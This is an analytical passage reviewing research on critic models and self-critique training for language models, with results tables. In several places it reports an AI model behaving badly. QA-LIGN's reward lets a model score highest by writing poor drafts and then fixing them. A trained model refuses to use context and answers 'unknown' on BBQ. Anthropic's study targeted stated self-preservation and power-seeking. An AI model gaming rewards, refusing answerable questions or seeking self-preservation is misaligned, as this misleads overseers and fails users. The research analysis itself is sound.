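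The first purpose-built critics learned to write critiques that looked good. In *Shepherd*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter critic at Meta on replies to answers from Stack Exchange and Reddit, plus 1,317 examples annotated by paid experts. They filtered the forum replies by votes and keywords, and also collected replies after which the author had edited the answer, an early way to check whether a critique led to a change. People who compared critiques from several models rated Shepherd's about as good as ChatGPT's. The questions were mostly about facts and reasoning.

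In *CRITIQUELLM*, Ke, Wen and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write critiques using a good reference answer, then rewrite them to remove comparisons to that reference. They trained a critic on the results. They mainly wanted a cheap way to grade answers to general requests, but they also report that the critic's critiques improved ChatGPT's answers.

Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, rewarded critics for the revisions their critiques led to, rather than for how good the critiques looked. For each draft, a critic wrote four critiques, and the model that had written the draft revised it five times with each one. A model judge compared every revision with the draft twice, once in each order. A critique's utility is the share of these comparisons that its revisions won, with ties counting as half. If three of the five revisions beat the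 draft in both orders, one ties and one loses, the utility is 0.7.

Training then pushes the critic's probability of writing a critique c from its original value p(c) towards

p*(c) ∝ p(c) · exp(utility(c) / β)

where β controls how strongly utility counts. With β = 0.1, the value in the experiments, a critique with a utility of 0.8 gains a factor of e², or about 7.4, over one with a utility of 0.6. For comparison, Yu and colleagues trained another critic in the older way, on a judge's preferences between critiques.

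The tasks were conversation, summarisation, factual questions, mathematics and code, none of them chosen for ethical content. GPT-4 compared the final revisions with the drafts. Direct revision had an average utility of 72.6%. Using an untrained LLaMA-3-8B critic raised utility to 75.8%. Training that critic on revisions raised utility to 84.3%, above the 82.2% for an untrained 70B critic, while training it on preferences between critiques instead lowered utility to 72.9%.

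Three doctoral students in computing also compared the critics' work on 200 drafts. The same weak reviser, LLaMA-2-7B, wrote all of the revisions.

| Critic trained on revisions, compared with | Critiques: won / tied / lost | Revisions: won / tied / lost |
|---|---|---|
| The same 8B critic, untrained | 48% / 35% / 17% | 49% / 24.5% / 26.5% |
| The 8B critic trained on critique preferences | 38% / 32.5% / 29.5% | 47.5% / 25.5% / 27% |
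| An untrained 70B critic | 66% / 18.5% / 15.5% | 43% / 33.5% / 23.5% |

This is better human evidence than most studies of revision have, because people read the revised answers themselves. They preferred answers revised using the trained critic's critiques, even to those revised using critiques from a model nearly nine times its size. How much people liked a critique did not reliably predict how good the revision would be. The critic trained on preferences came fairly close to the first trained critic when people judged critiques, but it led to no better revisions than the untrained critic did. In one case, it recommended citing academic studies, and the reviser made some up. The same could happen with value-laden answers, where "cite evidence for both sides" sounds like excellent advice but could lead the reviser to invent sources.

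The students did not compare revisions with drafts or with direct revision, so their ratings show which critic was better but not whether people would notice the benefit of a critique. In conversation, the task closest to giving advice, the critic trained on revisions beat the untrained one by 22 revisions to 9 out of 40 but lost to the one trained on preferences by 14 to 17, and these results are inconclusive because there were so few revisions.

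Yu and colleagues also tested Aligner, a separate small model that Ji and colleagues introduced in 2024. It rewrites a draft directly, without a critique. Its rewrites had a utility of 46.9%, meaning GPT-4 judged them slightly worse than the drafts, although its quality scores rose from 5.25 to 5.40 out of 10. The generators' own direct revisions scored higher, at 5.97. But Aligner was tested as a competitor, on tasks mostly far from ethics, and the students did not rate its rewrites, so the result is weak evidence about whether people would prefer its versions of value-laden answers.

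### TAIScore

A reward based only on the revision has a flaw, because the revision may improve for reasons unrelated to the critique. To avoid this, Kim and colleagues devised the Targeted Actionable Improvement Score, or TAIScore, which works as follows:

1. Qwen3-8B writes a draft.
2. The critic, which starts as another copy of Qwen3-8B, writes four critiques of it.
3. The generator revises the same draft four times, once with each critique.
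4. A model judge, gpt-oss-120B, reads the task, draft, critique and revision together. It scores whether the critique identifies a real and important weakness, whether the revision follows it, whether the criticised aspect improved and whether everything still fits the task.
5. With those four scores in view, the judge gives an overall score r from 1 to 10, which is the critic's reward.
6. Training compares each reward with the others for the same draft, using A = (r − mean) / standard deviation. Critiques with a positive A become more likely and those with a negative A less likely.

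If the four critiques score 8, 6, 6 and 4, the critic learns to write more like the first and less like the last. The draft and the reviser are the same for all four, so an easy assignment or a strong reviser can't raise one critique's score relative to the others.

Kim and colleagues then gave the untrained generator different kinds of feedback on the same WritingBench drafts, which averaged 72.33 out of 100.

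| Feedback to the reviser | Revision | Gain over draft |
|---|---|---|
| None (direct revision) | 73.30 | +0.97 |
| The same general critique every time | 73.34 | +1.01 |
| A TAIScore critique of another assignment | 72.88 | +0.55 |
| Untrained 120B critic | 73.82 | +1.49 |
| 8B critic rewarded for good-looking critiques | 74.23 | +1.90 |
| 8B critic rewarded for better revisions | 74.44 | +2.11 |
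| 8B critic trained with TAIScore | 75.11 | +2.78 |

This experiment includes a direct-revision arm, which most others lack, and a control that uses critiques of another assignment. Relative to direct revision, the untrained 120B critic added 0.52 points and the trained 8B critic added 1.81. Critiques of another assignment led to worse revisions than no critique, so the content of the critique mattered.

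The table has no untrained 8B critic, so we can't tell how much of the 1.81 points came from training. The comparison also doesn't fully control for information. The critic learned from thousands of the judge's scores and may have picked up what such judges like in writing, while the generator had no such training. A page of advice in the first prompt might give the generator some of that knowledge. The general critique is a weak version of this control, since it only asks for improvements in things like clarity and relevance.

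The generator did not need a critic when answering to achieve the gain. Kim and colleagues trained it to prefer revisions to drafts, and its first drafts then scored 75.96, higher than the critiqued revisions. The same training with the untrained 120B critic gave 75.41. When they alternated between training the critic and the generator for three rounds, the score reached 76.72.

Three students compared answers to 50 of the assignments without knowing which model wrote them. By majority vote, they preferred the generator trained with the TAIScore critic to the original in 42 cases and the original in 3. They also preferred it to the generator trained with the 120B critic, by 35 to 7. Their preferences agreed with the automatic scores, but they were comparing the first drafts of trained models. As with Constitutional AI, nobody asked them whether a critiqued revision was better than its own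 draft.

### Critics weaker than the reviser

If advice only has to be usable, the critic might not need to be as capable as the model it advises. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini criticise answers by the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, which then revised them. They used GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, and IFEval, which checks whether an answer obeys explicit instructions such as a word limit. They call IFEval an alignment task, but nothing in the study is value-laden.

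With one attempt per question, the weak critic raised accuracy from 61.6% to 72.1% on IFEval and from 50.5% to 52.0% on the science questions. On 60 competition mathematics problems, a 1.7B critic raised an 8B reviser's accuracy from 71.7% to 75.0%, a gain of two problems.

Jin and colleagues tested whether the quality of the critique mattered. They generated 16 drafts and critiques per question, picked one critique and gave it to the reviser with all 16 drafts. For the random-critic control, they picked the critique at random. For the worst-critic control, they looked for one that had turned a right answer wrong, and for the best critic, one that had turned a wrong answer right. The table shows how often at least one of the 16 final answers was correct.

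| Feedback | Science questions | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None, no revision | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| Critique of the same draft | 90.4% | 90.8% |
| Random critique of one attempt | 87.4% | 88.5% |
| Worst critique | 83.3% | 88.0% |
| Best critique | 92.4% | 90.9% |

On the science questions, revisions made with a random critique had about half of the gain, and those made with the worst critique had none. On IFEval, revisions made with the worst critique still had more than three-quarters of the gain. Either the gain came mostly from Phi-4 rereading the instructions, or the worst critiques were often not very bad, since some questions had no harmful critique. Testing revision without a critique would have helped decide between these explanations, but the study didn't do this.

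The figures for 16 attempts also make the method look better than it is. Someone guessing at random 16 times on a question with four options would pick the right answer at least once 99% of the time, so the critic may have raised these figures just by making the answers more varied. A user who asks for advice gets one answer, and the single-attempt results show a clear benefit only for following explicit instructions.

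Jin and colleagues then trained the stronger model to answer as though it had received the useful critiques. Its accuracy on IFEval peaked at 68.7%, up from 61.6%. On science questions, its accuracy rose from 38.2% to 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training. They decided which critiques were useful by checking whether the revised answer was correct, but value-laden questions have no answer key for this check.

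Yu and colleagues' results include the missing comparison with direct revision. The table shows the utility of revisions by five revisers, with LLaMA-3 models as critics.

| Reviser | No critique | Untrained 8B critic | Untrained 70B critic | 8B critic trained on revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 58.7% | 72.1% | 78.9% | 82.6% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 71.4% | 78.5% | 85.0% | 86.3% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 72.2% | 78.2% | 85.6% | 85.2% |
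| LLaMA-3-8B | 73.2% | 71.0% | 75.9% | 78.4% |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 87.5% | 79.4% | 85.5% | 89.1% |

A weak critic can help a strong reviser, but on these tasks it needed training first. The strongest reviser, LLaMA-3-70B, did worse with an untrained 8B critic than with no critic. After training, the same critic gave LLaMA-3-70B a slight advantage over direct revision, even though the training had not included this reviser.

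### Which explanation fits

Different blind spots explain little here. If they were the main benefit of a separate critic, one of similar ability should regularly beat self-critique. LLaMA-3-70B revised better with its own critiques (85.5%) than with LLaMA-2-70B's (79.1%). LLaMA-3-8B scored 71.0% with its own critiques, 65.2% with LLaMA-2-7B's and 72.8% with LLaMA-2-13B's. This test is weak because all of these models come from Meta and may share many blind spots. For value-laden answers, critics from developers in different countries would be better, since a model that takes one culture's view for granted is unlikely to notice when a closely related model does the same.

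A more knowledgeable critic does help, mostly when the reviser is weak. Replacing the untrained 8B critic with the 70B one raised LLaMA-2-7B's utility by 6.8 points, but LLaMA-3-70B did worse when it critiqued itself than when it revised directly. Averaged over all five revisers, the larger critic improved the quality score by only 0.11 out of 10, similar to the gains Kim and colleagues found with Llama models on writing.

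Training for revision explains more of what a critic adds than size does. In both studies that tried it, a trained 8B critic beat an untrained one many times its size, and people's ratings also favored the trained critic. A further test suggests that it matters which model's revisions the critic was trained on. Kim and colleagues used TAIScore to train two more critics on other models' revisions, then used those critics to help train Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B scored 74.62 with the critic trained for a 3B Llama model and 75.08 with the one trained for Qwen3-4B. Both scores are below the 75.41 it reached with the untrained 120B critic, so the small critic beat the larger one only when it had been trained on revisions by the model it was helping.

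The quality of the reviser still affects the final answer most, however much the revision relies on the critique. A developer with one strong model and one weak one should probably use the strong one to write and revise, and add a critic only if that produces better answers than revising without one.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to value-laden answers, because the only moral experiment here used an untrained critic and scored most answers against an answer key. Training a critic with TAIScore would mean asking a judge whether the criticised aspect of an answer had improved. A judge can easily tell whether a revised story has added a missing rival. But if the criticism is that an answer on gun ownership favours one side, the judge has to settle the disputed question itself, and the critic will learn the judge's view of it.

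## Models trained to critique their own drafts

A developer can train the generator to criticise its own drafts instead of running a separate critic. The trained model writes a draft, a critique and a revision in one response, and the user needs to see only the revision. Self-critique added little when researchers prompted models for it without training them to do it. Training makes the benefit of the critique harder to measure, because it can change the drafts as well as the revisions.

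### Rewarding improvement over the draft

If reinforcement learning rewards only the final answer, the model may learn to write a good first answer and never correct it. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this failure on questions with known answers. Its remedy was a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁), where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the first and second attempts and α is ideally above 1.

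*ReCrit* (2026) compared two training rewards using a 9-billion-parameter model and scientific questions. Before this training, revision produced a net gain of 0.11 percentage points. When training rewarded only the final answer, revision corrected 3.89% of answers and turned 3.72% from right to wrong, a net gain of 0.17 points. When training rewarded the change from draft to revision, it corrected 7.54% and turned 3.33% from right to wrong, a net gain of 4.21 points.

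For value-laden questions, a model judge has to supply the scores. Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2025), in *QA-LIGN*, had a judge answer 167 fixed questions about whether a response was helpful, honest and harmless. They started with a Llama model that answered harmful requests readily, showed it 500 examples of drafts with reflections and revisions, and then used reinforcement learning. When the revision's score R₂ was higher than the draft's score R₁, the reward was

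R₁ + R₂ + 10(R₂ − R₁) = 11R₂ − 9R₁

Under this formula, a draft that scores 0 followed by a revision that scores 1 earns 11. A draft that already scores 1, followed by an equally good revision, earns only 2. The model therefore earns the most by writing a poor draft and repairing it. Harmful drafts persisted after training. Dineen and colleagues expect longer training to remove them. This is possible, since they trained for only 100 steps, but the formula does little to reward better drafts.

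The revisions became safer. Across six safety benchmarks, a classifier rated 18.7% of them unsafe, compared with 34.9% of answers from a model trained for the same number of steps on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. With eight times as many steps, that model's rate fell to 18.4%. No people rated the answers, and the three principles stayed the same throughout.

### How Reflect-Reasoning works

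Reflect-Reasoning, the trained version of the Reflect loop, changes the principles from prompt to prompt, so the model has to learn to apply any list it is given. Bell and colleagues trained it on 125 principles that people had proposed for AI systems and tested it on 16 others. Many of the training prompts came from collections designed to provoke harmful answers or raise controversial subjects.

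In the first phase, the model learned the format. It wrote drafts with 8 to 15 principles in its prompt. GPT-4.1 then decided whether each draft needed revision and, if so, wrote the critique and the revision. The researchers fine-tuned the model on these traces, two-thirds of which contained a revision.

In one trace, the draft refuses to help with separatist activities because they can lead to harm and conflict. The critique approves of the refusal but objects that it offers no lawful alternative. The revision still refuses, but suggests community forums, educational campaigns and taking part in democratic politics. The revision is more useful, but neither it nor the critique questions the assumption that promoting separatism is dangerous, even though legal parties campaign for independence in Scotland and Quebec. A model trained on such traces may also learn GPT-4.1's blind spots.

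The second phase uses reinforcement learning to improve the critiques and revisions. The model writes four responses to each prompt, and a judge makes two comparisons for each response:

- It compares the draft with a draft by the original, untrained model. A win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1.
- It compares the revision with the model's own draft. A win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −0.3. Leaving the draft alone scores 0.

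Winning both comparisons earns a bonus of 2, and each of these scores is multiplied by 0.2. A response therefore gets 0.8 if its draft and revision both win, 0.2 if its draft wins and the model doesn't revise it, and 0 if its draft loses but its revision wins. Unlike the formula in QA-LIGN, this removes the incentive to write bad drafts. The total reward also depends on the format, the length and how the final answer ranks among the four.

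The small penalty for a failed revision encourages the model to revise. Ignoring ties and the other parts of the reward, revising increases the expected reward if the revision wins more than about 23% of the time. After training, the four models with reported rates revised between 91% and 100% of their drafts, so they had hardly learned to recognise when a draft was good enough.

### Results on unseen principles

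Bell and colleagues trained five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and compared each with two baselines. The first was the model before this training, with the principles in its system prompt, the standing instructions it reads before the user's message. The second was the same model prompted to critique and revise its draft, using an adapted version of the procedure Bell and colleagues had introduced in Reflect.

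Both baselines received the same principles as the trained model at test time, so access to those principles cannot explain the difference. However, the trained model had additional information because it had learned from GPT-4.1's traces and thousands of decisions by a judge.

Claude Opus 4.8 judged which answers followed the unseen principles more closely. With ties counted as half a win, the trained models won 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons against the system-prompt baseline and 66.8% to 86.9% against prompted critique.

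Some of the unseen principles closely resemble ones used in training. One requirement in the test set, for instance, is that information be "accessible and age-appropriate", and a training principle is that responses be accessible and suitable for users of all ages. Professional codes are a harder test. The trained models won 59.9% to 86.3% of comparisons with prompted critique on nine principles of medical ethics, and 57.2% to 80.2% on 22 principles for financial professionals. On the financial principles, the trained Mistral model beat the system-prompt baseline only 51.5% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

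The results for legal ethics were worse and less reliable. With 12 legal principles, the trained Qwen model won 12.0% of comparisons against prompted critique, and with the full 53 it won 47.3%. Bell and colleagues left this domain out of their main results because they did not trust the judge there. People who rated another trained model's legal answers preferred them, but nobody rated Qwen's, so its poor result may be real.

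The judge also counted outright violations of the unseen general principles. Compared with prompted critique, training reduced the violation rate by 2.65 to 5.36 percentage points in four models. Qwen's rate rose by 0.34 points, which could be due to chance. Qwen still won 82.2% of its comparisons with prompted critique, so a model can win most comparisons without violating principles less often.

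The trained models refused requests about as often as the baselines but explained their refusals more. In 7.5% of their refusals, they offered neither an explanation nor an alternative based on the principles, compared with 18.1% for the system prompt and 14.3% for prompted critique. This seems to be an improvement for people whose requests the model refuses.

However, on BBQ questions where the context gave the answer, the trained model was correct 5.4% of the time, down from 48.8% for the untrained model with the same principles. If the story of the grandfather and grandson made clear which of them was struggling with the phone, the trained model would probably still answer that nobody could tell. The principles were to rely on the context and to answer "unknown" only when the context did not settle the question. On questions it did not settle, accuracy rose from 92.4% to 97.0%.

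Bell and colleagues acknowledge this loss of accuracy but emphasise that bias did not increase. A model that rarely names anyone has little chance to show bias. Its answers also break the instruction to use the context, so the training made the model more cautious without making it better at following these principles.

### What people judged

In the human study, 162 people recruited online each compared five pairs of answers. They were told to consider only the listed principles and say which answer followed them better, or that the two were similar. The study therefore can't show which answer was morally better or which one people would rather receive. The researchers also removed toxic and potentially upsetting prompts, which may have excluded some of the hardest cases.

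The table shows how often the raters' most common choice favoured the trained model. It counts ties as half and leaves out pairs with no single most common choice.

| Principles | Against system prompt | Pairs | Against prompted critique | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen general principles | 100.0% | 29 | 76.8% | 28 |
| Finance | 94.1% | 17 | 66.7% | 15 |
| Medicine | 92.1% | 19 | 75.0% | 18 |
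| Law | 88.2% | 17 | 80.0% | 15 |
| All | 94.5% | 82 | 75.0% | 76 |

The 95% confidence interval for the overall result is 89.0% to 98.8% against the system prompt and 65.8% to 84.2% against prompted critique. People saw a difference even when the other answer had also gone through critique and revision.

The study covered only one trained model, which is listed as Tulu-3-8B in the results but as Olmo-3-7B in the survey appendix. The model judge's scores for the same pairs are much closer to its usual scores for Tulu than for Olmo, which suggests the model was Tulu. Compared with prompted critique, training helped Tulu more than any other model, so people might see less difference in the others.

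Counting only the raters' most common choice also makes the preference look stronger than it was among individuals. On the general principles, 69.9% of individual ratings favoured the trained model over prompted critique, compared with 76.8% of the most common choices. On finance, 56.9% of individual ratings favoured the trained model, with a margin of error of 10 points. Raters often disagreed. Depending on the domain, a rater matched the others' most common choice in 52% to 73% of cases, compared with about a third for random guessing among three options.

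Overall, leaving out law, people preferred the trained model 85.3% of the time and the judge preferred it 91.3% of the time, which suggests a slight bias in the judge. A larger problem, which these overall figures obscure, is that the judge's reliability depended on where the other answer came from. The judge agreed with the human majority in 90% to 100% of cases when that answer came from the system-prompt baseline. When it came from prompted critique, they agreed in only 61% of cases on the general principles, 56% on medicine and 47% on finance. The comparison with prompted critique is the most informative about the value of training, but the judge is least reliable there, so the win rates of 66.8% to 86.9% deserve less confidence than the higher ones.

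### Distillation, extra revisions and longer answers

The trained Tulu might simply be copying GPT-4.1, the stronger model that wrote the critiques and revisions used in Tulu's first phase of training. This kind of copying is called distillation. Bell and colleagues tested Tulu after the first phase alone, and again after reinforcement learning with the untrained Tulu as judge.

| Training | Wins against system prompt | Wins against prompted critique |
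|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on GPT-4.1's traces | 78.2% | 64.4% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning with Tulu as judge | 89.2% | 79.7% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning with a stronger judge | 94.7% | 86.9% |

Distillation explains much of the improvement, since the fine-tuned model already beat both baselines, but it can't explain all of it, because a judge no stronger than the original model still produced a large further gain. Even that version began with GPT-4.1's traces, though. A version that learned only from its own critiques would show whether a model can develop the skill without a stronger teacher.

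The trained models may also win because they revise more often. With prompted critique, Qwen revised 21% of its drafts and Mistral 99%. After training, both revised nearly all of them. The trained models' answers were also about twice as long on average, and a judge may prefer longer answers. The next table shows the trained models' win rates against prompted critique on the unseen principles for all prompts, for prompts where both methods revised, and for prompts where both revised and the trained model's answer was not longer than the prompted model's.

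| Model | All prompts | Both revised | Both revised, answer no longer | Average increase in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 66.8% | 55.0% ± 5.5 | 45.2% ± 12.1 | 63% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 84.5% | 58.6% ± 10.7 | too few answers | 134% |
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 82.2% | 64.6% ± 7.1 | too few answers | 163% |
| Mistral-7B | 77.0% | 76.9% ± 3.6 | 73.1% ± 9.1 | 41% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 86.9% | 82.9% ± 3.9 | 75.8% ± 9.7 | 64% |

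Neither explanation works for Mistral and Tulu. Both models kept most of their advantage when the other method also revised and wrote at least as much. Mistral already revised almost every draft before training, so training must have improved the revisions.

For the two Olmo models, the advantage nearly disappears when both methods revise, and their intervals include 50%. If Olmo-3-7B answered about 490 prompts, as Tulu did, its trained version won roughly 80% of the comparisons in which at least one method did not revise its draft. In nearly all of those, the prompted version had not revised. A developer might get much of this benefit by instructing the untrained model to revise every time. However, the subset where both methods revised is an imperfect control because it over-represents prompts where the untrained model had noticed a problem.

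Bell and colleagues conclude that win rates stay largely consistent when they limit length. Their data support this for Mistral and Tulu, but Olmo-3-7B won fewer than half of the length-limited comparisons, and the two larger models had at most 11 eligible answers each. The test also covers only comparisons with prompted critique. Under the general principles, Tulu's answers averaged 84 tokens with the system prompt and 255 after training, so the human raters' unanimous majorities came from comparing short answers with much longer ones. Some of the extra length may have been useful, as when a refusal came with an alternative, but the study can't show how much.

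### Whether the model needs to learn critique at all

Three of the five models were unfinished versions that their developers had fine-tuned on example answers but not yet trained with reinforcement learning, so almost any reinforcement learning for following principles might have helped them. Showing that learning to critique matters would require a comparison with the same model trained, using the same judge, to write good answers directly.

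The closest comparison is between Reflect-Reasoning and a model that was trained with a replication of Constitutional AI and answered without writing a critique. Reflect-Reasoning won 77.1% of comparisons when both models had the general principles in their prompts. But the Constitutional AI model was trained with a different algorithm, so the result does not isolate the effect of the critique.

In *R2-Write*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closer to the missing test, though their tasks were creative writing and research reports rather than ethical questions. One model wrote drafts and another criticised them. The writer restated each criticism as if it were its own thought and revised, and the researchers kept only revisions that scored higher. They then trained Qwen3-8B on different parts of this material and on other data. Model judges scored the results on WritingBench out of 100.

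| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 71.84 |
| Final answers only | 76.70 |
| A larger model's ordinary reasoning and answers | 78.82 |
| Reasoning with critiques and revisions, plus final answers | 80.71 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 78.42 |
| Larger model's reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 80.22 |
| Critiques and revisions, then reinforcement learning | 82.22 |
| The same, with a reward for sound critiques | 83.80 |

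Training on the critiques and revisions as well as the final answers raised the model's score by 4.0 points over training on the final answers alone. Some of that gain may come from the additional writing before each answer. The advantage over a model trained on ordinary reasoning was 1.9 points, and it stayed about the same after reinforcement learning. The model in the last row was also rewarded for critiques that identify a real problem, propose a suitable change and lead to that change in the answer. This reward raised the score by another 1.6 points and shortened the reasoning by a fifth.

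Learning to critique therefore seems to help with writing, but reinforcement learning without critique produced over half of the total gain. If the same is true of value-laden answers, much of Reflect-Reasoning's advantage over the system prompt could come from training unrelated to critique.

Comparing the trained model's revisions with its own drafts would help settle this, but the human raters never did so. Training rewarded those drafts for beating the original model's, so they may already be much better, as the first drafts of Kim and colleagues' generator were after training. If raters saw little difference between draft and revision, a developer could use the draft and avoid generating most of the tokens, since a full response averages 1,424 tokens compared with 238 for the system-prompt baseline. The untrained model could also write six answers with that many tokens and choose one,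 but Bell and colleagues did not compare the trained model with this approach either.

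## Specific principles compared with general ones

Rewriting a principle takes much less work than training a critic, since a developer only has to change a sentence in the prompt. The difficulty is deciding how specific to make it. A general principle such as "Be ethical" covers almost any fault in a value-laden answer, but it leaves the critic to decide what to look for. A critic can check a draft directly against a specific principle such as "Do not assume that the user's family supports them", but that principle covers only one fault.

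### How a principle enters the critique

*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives the full prompts for a critique-and-revision loop like the one in Constitutional AI. The critic's prompt contains the draft, a principle drawn at random from a list of ten, and an instruction to identify issues with the draft relative to that principle. The critic returns a short rationale and a list of required changes. The reviser then gets the user's request, the draft and the critique, with an instruction to refuse unsafe requests. The reviser is not given the principle, so the principle's wording can affect the revision only through the critique.

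Suppose a user wants revenge on a colleague who took credit for their work, and the draft suggests spreading a rumour. One principle in the study is to avoid providing false or harmful information to anyone, and a critic given this principle would probably object to the rumour. A critic given another principle, to use clear structure with paragraphs and elaboration, may only ask for better paragraphs, and the revision will then be better organised but still suggest the rumour. The second principle is more specific, but a specific principle helps only if it addresses a fault in the draft.

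General principles have a different weakness, which is that they don't specify which faults to look for. A critic told to check that the answer upholds ethical standards might object to the harm to the colleague, the dishonesty or the failure to consider the colleague's side. It might also miss all three and praise the draft for standing up to injustice. But a critic using a general principle can catch faults that nobody thought to list.

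The specificity of the critique also matters. When Madaan and colleagues introduced Self-Refine in 2023, they compared specific feedback, which points to a particular change, with generic feedback and no feedback. Specific feedback led to the best revisions, and generic feedback was better than none. The tasks, which included speeding up computer code and reversing the sentiment of a review, did not involve ethical questions. Specificity improved the critique here because advice about a particular line of code depends on the draft and could not have been in the first prompt. But a specific principle does not guarantee a specific critique, and a good critic may write one from a general principle.

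To test whether a specific principle improves the critique or only gives the model more information, a researcher would include the specific principle in every first prompt and give the critic either that principle or a general one. None of the studies below makes this comparison.

### One general principle in training

The best-known comparison, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023), tested principles used for AI feedback in training. A model read two finished answers and chose the better one according to a principle. No model critiqued or revised the answers.

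Researchers at Anthropic wanted to discourage statements that suggest dangerous motives. They picked five traits: a stated desire for power, self-preservation or self-replication, a taste for risk, and insistence on the AI's own identity. For each trait, they generated questions that might bring it out and had a small model write two answers to each. A 175-billion-parameter model then chose between the answers using one of four principles written for that trait. Finally, they trained a preference model on these choices to score new answers the same way.

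The general version replaced the specific principles with a constitution about doing what is best for humanity. One preference model was trained on the same questions and pairs of answers as before, so only the principles differed. Another was trained on 97,706 questions about a much wider range of traits.

At the largest model size, the general principles worked nearly as well as the specific ones for some traits. They worked worst for insistence on identity, where the preference models favoured the harmless answer nearly 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less closely connected to the good of humanity. That seems right, since a reader who had only the general principle might well see no harm in an AI that wants to define itself. A developer who does see harm in it has to state that in a specific principle, which is how specific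 principles give finer control.

However, the preference model trained with the specific principles did worse than those trained with the general principles on 500 pairs of answers where four crowdworkers had agreed which was less harmful. These pairs involved ordinary harms, which the principles about power and survival did not mention. The general preference model with the wider set of questions even did better than one trained on people's judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness.

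Two details limit what we can conclude from the study about general principles. First, the "single principle" was a set of nine, and several refer indirectly to the faults in question. One is to choose the answer that shows the AI puts the good of humanity before its own interests, which is fairly close to naming self-preservation. Second, Kundu and colleagues report that the general principles were effective only at 175 billion parameters, and not at 52 billion or below, but they varied only the size of the preference model that learned from the choices. The model that read the principles and made the choices always had 175 billion parameters, so the result doesn't show that a smaller critic would fail to apply a general principle to a draft.

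Crowdworkers compared assistants trained with these preference models. They judged an assistant trained on the general principles, together with human ratings of helpfulness, to be nearly as harmless as one trained on the usual harmlessness principles of Constitutional AI. Without the helpfulness ratings, the assistant became evasive as training went on. Even the version with those ratings declined to say whether a country should welcome immigrants, saying that people should decide such matters. This answer reflects the model's own interpretation of what is best for humanity. Many readers would approve of it, but other interpretations are possible. Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that a short constitution leaves important questions about values to an opaque model.

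In this study, the specific principles only gave the model more information, since there was no critique for them to improve. They supplied the view that an AI should not insist on its own identity, which the model had not reliably worked out from the general principles.

### Guidance written by psychologists

Some principles are specific to a kind of task. In cognitive reappraisal, a technique from psychology, a person learns to interpret an upsetting situation differently. For instance, a man who blames himself for a break-up might consider that a relationship takes effort from both partners. In *Large Language Models are Capable of Offering Cognitive Reappraisal, if Guided*, Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had psychologists write guidance, called RESORT, to help language models offer this kind of support.

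The guidance covers six aspects of a situation, including whether the person is responsible for it, can cope with it and can control it. When responsibility is at issue, the model should reassure people who worry about things they did not cause, but kindly encourage those who have behaved badly to consider their part in what happened. Telling these cases apart takes moral judgement, so the replies are value-laden even though their purpose is emotional support.

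In the one-pass version, the model gets a person's post and the guidance on one aspect, and writes a reply. In the iterative version, it writes a reply using the guidance on the first aspect, then revises it using the guidance on each of the others in turn. If P is the post and C₁ to C₆ are the six pieces of guidance, the replies are

r₁ = M(P, C₁), and then r_d = M(P, r_{d−1}, C_d) for d = 2 to 6

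where M is the model. No critic comments on the draft at any point. The iterative version is a form of direct revision in which the reviser gets a new principle at every step.

The researchers compared both versions with a general request to help the writer of a post reappraise the situation, and with unguided refinement, which repeats that request as feedback. They also tried having the model first assess how the writer saw the situation. The posts came from Reddit forums on anxiety, anger, parenting and Covid-19. Four psychologists with master's or doctoral degrees rated the replies for alignment with the guidance (out of 10) and empathy (out of 5), with two psychologists rating each reply.

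| Setup | Mistral-7B: alignment | Mistral-7B: empathy | GPT-4 Turbo: empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| General request | 4.36 | 2.86 | 3.31 |
| Unguided refinement | 4.14 | 2.64 | 2.56 |
| Guidance, one pass | 6.50 | 3.43 | 3.81 |
| Guidance, iterative | 7.43 | 3.71 | 3.88 |
| Assessment and guidance, one pass | 6.71 | 2.79 | 3.50 |
| Assessment and guidance, iterative | 5.71 | 3.14 | 4.25 |

Unguided refinement made the replies less empathetic than a single answer to the general request. The same happened with Llama-2-13B, whose empathy score fell from 3.88 to 2.88. Every prompt ended with an instruction to be concise and brief, so repeated refinement may have removed expressions of sympathy. Guided refinement had the same instruction at every step but produced longer replies and higher scores. These scores, from experts who read the replies, are good evidence that revising with specific guidance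 is better than revising without it.

Most of the improvement from guidance came in the first pass. GPT-4 Turbo's alignment score was 3.88 with the general request, 7.31 with guidance in one pass and 7.81 with iterative guidance. The first pass therefore accounts for 3.43 of the 3.93 points gained, and for 2.14 of 3.07 with Mistral-7B. Some of the further gain from iteration may come from the additional guidance, since the iterative version used all six pieces and the one-pass version used only one.

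The differences between the two guided versions are also uncertain because the samples were small. The psychologists rated 184 model-written replies, spread over three models and eight setups, so each average covers about eight replies. Iterative scores rose for GPT-4 Turbo and fell for Mistral when the situation was assessed first, but either change could be due to chance.

The alignment scores also favour the guided models because the psychologists scored replies against guidance that only those models had seen. This advantage shows in a comparison with 20 example replies that a doctoral student in psychology wrote for the study. The student's replies scored 5.79 for alignment and 3.79 for empathy, while GPT-4 Turbo with one pass of guidance scored much higher on alignment (7.31) but about the same on empathy (3.81). The people who wrote the posts didn't rate any replies, so the study can't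 show which ones they would have found most helpful.

RESORT shows that specific guidance improves the answer, mainly because it gives the model more information. It can't show how specific guidance affects a critique, because neither version included one.

### Principles written for a single question

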